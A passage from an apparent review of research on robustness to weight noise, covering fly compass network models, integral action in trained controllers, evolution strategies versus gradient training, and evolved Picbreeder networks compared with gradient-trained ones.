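The closest direct test is by Yad and Nabila (2026), in *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*. They built model networks from wiring maps of the compass in four fruit flies. The compass is a circuit that tracks the direction the fly is facing. Training adjusted the strength of each neuron's or cell type's outgoing connections until the network could hold a heading.

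Without noise, the trained networks had errors of 0.3° to 1.6° after 40 steps, and most held the heading on a nearly perfect ring. Changing all the weights by 1% raised the error to between 10° and 28° in the networks tested. This is consistent with Fenichel's theorem, which covers only sufficiently small changes. A loss of 1% per step compounds to 33% over 40 steps.

Yad and Nabila then trained networks with noise. At full strength, the noise typically scaled all the weights together by about 3% and individual connections by about 10%, removed 5% of connections, and disturbed the units' activity. The table gives the median errors when the networks were tested without noise.

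| Noise level in training | Error with normal weights | Error with all weights reduced by 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6° | 67° |
| 0.25 | 7.9° | 46° |
| 0.5 | 11.7° | 25° |
| 1 | 21.4° | 22° |

At the highest noise level, reducing the weights hardly mattered, but the networks were already imprecise. Their average error was about 22°, the same as if they could store only four evenly spaced headings. Weight noise might therefore have led to discrete levels, as in the circuit of Koulakov and colleagues, but the errors alone are not enough to establish this or to separate the effect of weight noise from that of the other disturbances.

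Some networks with shuffled wiring stored the heading on a distorted loop but were just as sensitive to a 1% change, so an imperfect ring was not enough for robustness. In real flies, the mean squared drift of the compass over 40 seconds was about eight times as large in darkness as with a bright visual cue. The fly may therefore rely on vision to correct an imprecise memory.

*Decoupling the clocks of learning and computing in spiking neural networks* (2026) also trained recurrent networks with weight noise redrawn for every batch. Those networks did not have to hold a value, so the experiment does not test whether such noise favors an integrator.

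### Changing the controlled object or the controller

Engineers who train controllers usually vary the controlled object rather than the controller's own weights. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a robot driving up a slope stays slightly too slow if its controller responds only to the current error. Training on many slopes therefore rewards an integrator, whereas noise on the controller's weights can damage the integrator.

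In the toy circuit, a belongs to the controlled object, while k and the leak rate ℓ belong to the controller. Wonham's form of the internal model principle covers changes in the outside world and the controlled object. The theorems about chemical networks also cover changes in most of the controller's reaction rates, but a recurrent network has no stoichiometry to protect it against changes in its weights.

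Engineers often add the integrator themselves, even when the controlled object varies. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds one to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, which otherwise tend to leave a lasting error. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) similarly calculates the accumulated error separately and gives it as an input to a network controlling a device that confines hot plasma with magnets. A recurrent network could learn to approximate this integral, but the researchers judged that it would be more likely to overfit the simulator.

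A drone controller described in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) learned to use integral action against disturbances in simulation, but it still left a lasting error in real flight. The researchers tried several remedies, including an integrator without decay, but none removed the error completely. They finally compensated by adding an estimate of the error to the controller's targets.

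*Stochasticity and Robustness in Spiking Neural Networks* (2019) changed the weights of controllers already trained to balance a pole. Networks with noisy neurons tolerated larger weight changes than those without, much as noise during development made Kaneko's gene networks robust to mutation. But balancing a pole does not in itself require an integrator. No published experiment appears to have trained a recurrent controller under lasting changes to its own weights and then looked for integral action inside it.

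## Evolved and gradient-trained networks compared on the same tasks

Evolution strategies, a family of training methods, do give a controller lasting errors in its own weights. The program keeps one central set of weights and repeats three steps:

1. Make many copies of the network and add a small random number to every weight in each copy.
2. Run each copy through a whole trial and record its score.
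3. Average the copies' random changes, giving more weight to those of high-scoring copies, and move the central weights in that direction.

Each copy keeps its errors for the whole trial, so a controller with memory would have time to correct for them. The main comparison with gradient training used networks without memory, which can only become less sensitive to the errors.

### The average score of a cloud of weights

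Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, point out that this procedure does not maximize the score f of the central weights w. It maximizes

J(w) = average of f(w + ε),

where ε is Gaussian noise with a fixed standard deviation σ on every weight. This is training under weight noise, so the penalty on curvature derived earlier applies here too.

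For example, suppose that the score depends on one weight and has two bell-shaped peaks, one with a height of 1 and a width of 0.01, the other with a height of 0.8 and a width of 0.1. At σ = 0.02, a cloud of copies centered on the narrow peak scores 0.45 on average, and one centered on the broad peak scores 0.78. At σ = 0.002, the averages are 0.98 and 0.80, so the cloud on the narrow peak scores higher. This reversal has the same cause as survival of the flattest.

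The cloud's average score can improve while the central network's score gets worse. Lehman and colleagues built a hill-shaped landscape with a hole at the top, where the score is zero. At σ = 0.16, the method moved the center of the cloud into the hole because most copies still landed on the high ground around it. At σ = 0.002, the center stopped at the edge of the hole.

*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that, with enough copies, the update matches an estimate of the slope based on the score differences between each copy and the central network. This is consistent with the account above, because the estimate uses the same copies at the same distances and so also measures the slope of the cloud's average. That slope matches the slope at the center only when σ is small.

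### Robustness on a walking task

Lehman and colleagues compared three methods of training a network with about 167,000 weights to make a simulated humanoid walk. The first was an evolution strategy with σ = 0.02. The second was a genetic algorithm that mutates about 12,500 networks per generation and keeps the best 5%. The third was TRPO, a gradient-based method that learns from reward without adding noise to the weights. The researchers took ten networks from each method, all scoring about 6,000, which counts as competent walking.

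They then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of each network and divided the copies' median score by the original score. With noise of 0.02 on every weight, the networks from the evolution strategy kept a significantly larger share of their performance than the others. TRPO's networks came second. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when the noise was as small as the mutations used to evolve them, about 0.002.

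Mutation and selection are therefore not enough to make a network robust. The genetic algorithm rewards a parent for its best offspring, whereas the evolution strategy rewards it for its offspring's average score. Suppose half the population descends from parent A, whose offspring all score 90, and half from parent B, whose offspring score 100 one time in ten and zero otherwise. The top 5% then all descend from B, although A's offspring score nine times as much on average.

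The two evolutionary methods also used different amounts of noise. The genetic algorithm failed with larger mutations because too few mutants still walked well enough, so the researchers could not compare the methods at the same noise level.

Part of the difference could also come from the size of the weights. With its step size of 0.01, the evolution strategy could move a weight by roughly 1 in its 100 updates, while 1,000 random mutations of 0.00224 typically add up to 0.07. If the evolution strategy produced larger weights, noise of 0.02 changed them by a smaller proportion. The experiment shows robustness to noise of a fixed size, and networks with that robustness may not be robust to proportional changes.

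### Evolution strategies on language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of language models with billions of parameters, and the method outperformed established reinforcement learning methods. The robustness they report is reliable results across different starting models, not tolerance of changes to a model's own parameters.

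Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that every copy with perturbed weights can score worse than the central model throughout fine-tuning, even as the central model keeps improving. This can happen because curvature lowers all the copies' scores by a similar amount, while the slope makes some fall less than others. If curvature lowers each copy's score by 0.05 and the slope changes it by between −0.01 and 0.01, every copy scores worse than the central model, but the differences between their scores still show which way to move it.

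The method's objective includes the 0.05 drop in performance, so training should in principle reduce it. But where every copy still performs worse than the original model, the model has not become fully tolerant of even the noise used to train it. To find out whether it has become more tolerant than a model trained by reinforcement learning, researchers would have to perturb both models by the same amount.

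### An equivalence in the limit of small steps

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, claim that stochastic gradient descent is formally equivalent to evolutionary algorithms that try random changes to the weights, evaluate each separately and keep the best. They exclude methods that combine several changes, such as evolution strategies.

The theorem is that if the loss is smooth and its gradient is not zero, the chosen change approaches the gradient step as the number of trials goes to infinity and the permitted step size goes to zero. A smooth surface looks like a flat slope from close up, so the best point within a small distance is straight down the slope. With enough random trials, one will land close to that point.

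Running that many trials is impractical. In 100 dimensions, a random direction has about one chance in 10³¹ of falling within 30 degrees of the gradient. Kucharavy and colleagues argue that large networks have many useful directions, so a search does not need to come that close to the gradient. They trained a digit classifier with 9,854 parameters to more than 60% accuracy in 800 steps, using 20 trials per step.

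The equivalence does not extend to a preference for robustness. In the limit of infinitely small steps, curvature has no effect, so both methods follow the slope. The theory also assumes that mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, and under that condition a population gains no robustness from its neutral network.

Kucharavy and colleagues separately propose that a flat minimum reflects redundant features, such as several independent clues to the same digit. They trained classifiers on eight of the ten digits and then introduced the other two. A wide network trained with dropout and small batches reached a flatter minimum than one of the same width trained with large batches and no dropout. It also tolerated more corruption of its input images and features, but it did not learn the new digits faster once its better performance on the old ones was taken into account.

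This supports the distinction between robustness and generalization, but not necessarily the claim that redundancy explains the flatness. Dropout directly encourages redundant features, so they may have appeared alongside the flatness without causing it. Sharpness-aware minimization can even reach flat solutions with fewer active units.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks with nearly identical outputs but very different histories. (The lead author, Akarsh Kumar, is not the Kumar of the study on rounding.) The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by taking the coordinates of each point and returning its color. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set with mutations.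 Mutations could change weights or add units and connections. Other users could continue from any published picture.

Kumar and colleagues chose evolved networks that produce pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. They rewrote each network in ordinary layers without changing its computation, then used gradient descent to train a network with the same layers, from random weights, to reproduce the picture. The input is a position in the picture, so they could also display each hidden unit's activity as a picture.

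In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted. The gradient-trained network contained irregular patches that combined into a symmetric skull only at the output. To see how the networks responded to parameter changes, the researchers performed weight sweeps, gradually varying one weight while keeping the others fixed.

| Picture | Changes in the evolved network | Changes in the gradient-trained network |
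|---|---|---|
| Skull | The mouth opens, or one eye winks | The skull becomes distorted and loses its symmetry |
| Butterfly | The shape changes but the wings still match | The wings often stop matching |
| Apple | The stem swings while the body stays the same | The stem changes along with the size of the apple |

Kumar and colleagues call the evolved representations unified and factored. A unified network represents a regularity such as symmetry once and reuses it wherever it applies, and a factored network keeps independent features separate. The researchers call the gradient-trained representations fractured and entangled, because these networks represent the same regularity in several places and mix unrelated features.

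An orderly response to a weight change is robustness only in a loose sense. Changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, so the output is sensitive to that weight, but the picture is still a skull. A unified representation might also be more vulnerable to the loss of a part, since both sides of the skull depend on the same units. Dropout favors copies, so it might encourage what Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

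### Objections and later tests

Three pictures are a small sample, and the researchers chose which sweeps to show. They tried to show both kinds of network at their best while keeping the examples representative, and they published the full set. They also cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga and co-workers that found such orderly control was common in Picbreeder networks. That makes the three pictures less likely to be flukes, but it is little evidence about networks for other tasks.

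Another possibility is that the gradient-trained features are orderly but spread across units, so the order can't be seen by viewing one unit or changing one weight. Kumar and colleagues therefore looked for the main directions of variation in each layer and changed weights together in random directions. The features looked slightly more organized, but the weight changes still distorted the skull. Networks made only of ReLUs also had disorganized features.

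The difference in wiring is harder to dismiss. Both networks had the same layers, but the evolved one used only a few of the possible connections, while gradient descent could use them all. When Kumar and colleagues restricted gradient descent to the evolved network's original wiring, training got stuck in all three attempts before reproducing the skull picture.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, had more success. They kept the evolved wiring in the layered network, randomized the other weights and trained it again. Some of the resulting features were symmetric, so the wiring accounts for part of the difference. They also started with a dense network and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer. This reduced the network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its features more orderly.

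Do and colleagues also replaced judgment by eye with a score. They changed each nonzero weight separately and asked a vision-language model, which can interpret pictures, whether the result still showed the same object. After their pruning method, at most 18% to 28% of the weights passed, depending on the picture, compared with 57% to 86% in the evolved networks. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights scored zero. Which connections remain therefore matters more than how many, but even their pruning method closed only part of the gap with the evolved networks.

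Some critics ask why disorder inside a network should matter if the network works. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers, reports the objection that fractured representations may have advantages nobody understands yet. He finds this implausible because modular systems are easier to build on. His reasoning is sensible but needed testing.

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) retrained evolved and gradient-trained networks on part of a picture. In one task, they trained only on the mouth region of a skull, moving it toward an open mouth in small steps and then back again, 30 times. The evolved network kept the rest of the face largely intact, while the gradient-trained network gradually corrupted it. The evolved networks also did better on the other three tasks with changes that suited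 their structure, but all the networks forgot when the task was to paint an X on one side of the skull.

A network that computes |x| can be built by hand to add max(0, x) and max(0, −x), with one shared weight that can change the slope on both sides. Retraining it only on positive x can therefore change the slope and then restore it without damaging the negative side. This worked when Lehman and Stanley changed the slope from 1 to 0.25 in at least five steps, but a single large step damaged the shared structure.

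Several controls support the picture result. Lehman and Stanley tuned the gradient-trained networks' size and training method, but the evolved networks still forgot less. The advantage also remained for two targets made by an image-editing model instead of by the evolved network, although not every such target worked as well. Adding spare units to the evolved networks increased forgetting. So redundancy that would protect a network from random damage may make it less robust to further training, because the update can fit the new data through the spare units instead of the shared structure.

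### Mutation, growth, changing goals and human choice

Picbreeder differed from gradient training in at least four ways. Its networks changed by mutation, they started small and grew, its users had no fixed target, and people chose which networks to keep evolving.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, ran Picbreeder's algorithm with its mutation and growth intact, but scored each network by its resemblance to a fixed target picture. In 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, the algorithm never reproduced the skull image that Picbreeder users had reached in 74 generations. It matched a simple crescent in 11 runs, but the networks averaged 26 connections, compared with 7 in the original.

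Mutation and growth are therefore not enough to produce compact networks. But the evidence for bloat comes only from the simple pictures. The displayed networks that failed to draw the skull had 22 to 29 connections, fewer than the 57 in the original network. Network size is also only an indirect sign of how orderly a representation is.

Changing goals could matter because they affect the order in which features appear. The skull's ancestors included a crescent and a dish, and symmetry arose between generations 20 and 36, long before the skull appeared. Later mutations built on that symmetry. Selecting for resemblance to a skull would have eliminated many of these ancestors, and gradient descent also moved directly toward the target. Kumar and colleagues think this history may matter more than the particular evolutionary algorithm.

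*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) tested whether the choosers had to be human by replacing them with vision-language models. One resulting skull changed fairly smoothly in weight sweeps and usually remained a skull, but no weight cleanly controlled a single feature such as the mouth. Smooth responses therefore don't require direct human choice, though it may help separate the features. Since these models learned from human pictures and descriptions, their choices may still reflect human taste.

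Regular features may not require any of the four. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network by gradient descent to draw the butterfly while a second network learned to compress its hidden activity. An extra penalty discouraged activity that the second network could not easily reconstruct. The features became more regular than after ordinary training. With the same penalty, a transformer generalized on division modulo 97 in about a twelfth of the steps it needed with weight decay alone. However, the penalty favors something close to regular features, so their appearance does not establish that the network also responds to weight changes as the evolved butterfly does.

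Mutation pressure is the hardest of the four to isolate. Picbreeder users chose among mutated copies, so they had little reason to continue a lineage whose copies were mostly unrecognizable. This could favor networks that respond to mutation in an orderly way. But users also had little reason to continue a lineage whose pictures never changed, so the pressure would favor appealing changes over strict robustness. Vision-language models can now do the choosing, so researchers could vary mutation size while keeping the choosers the same.
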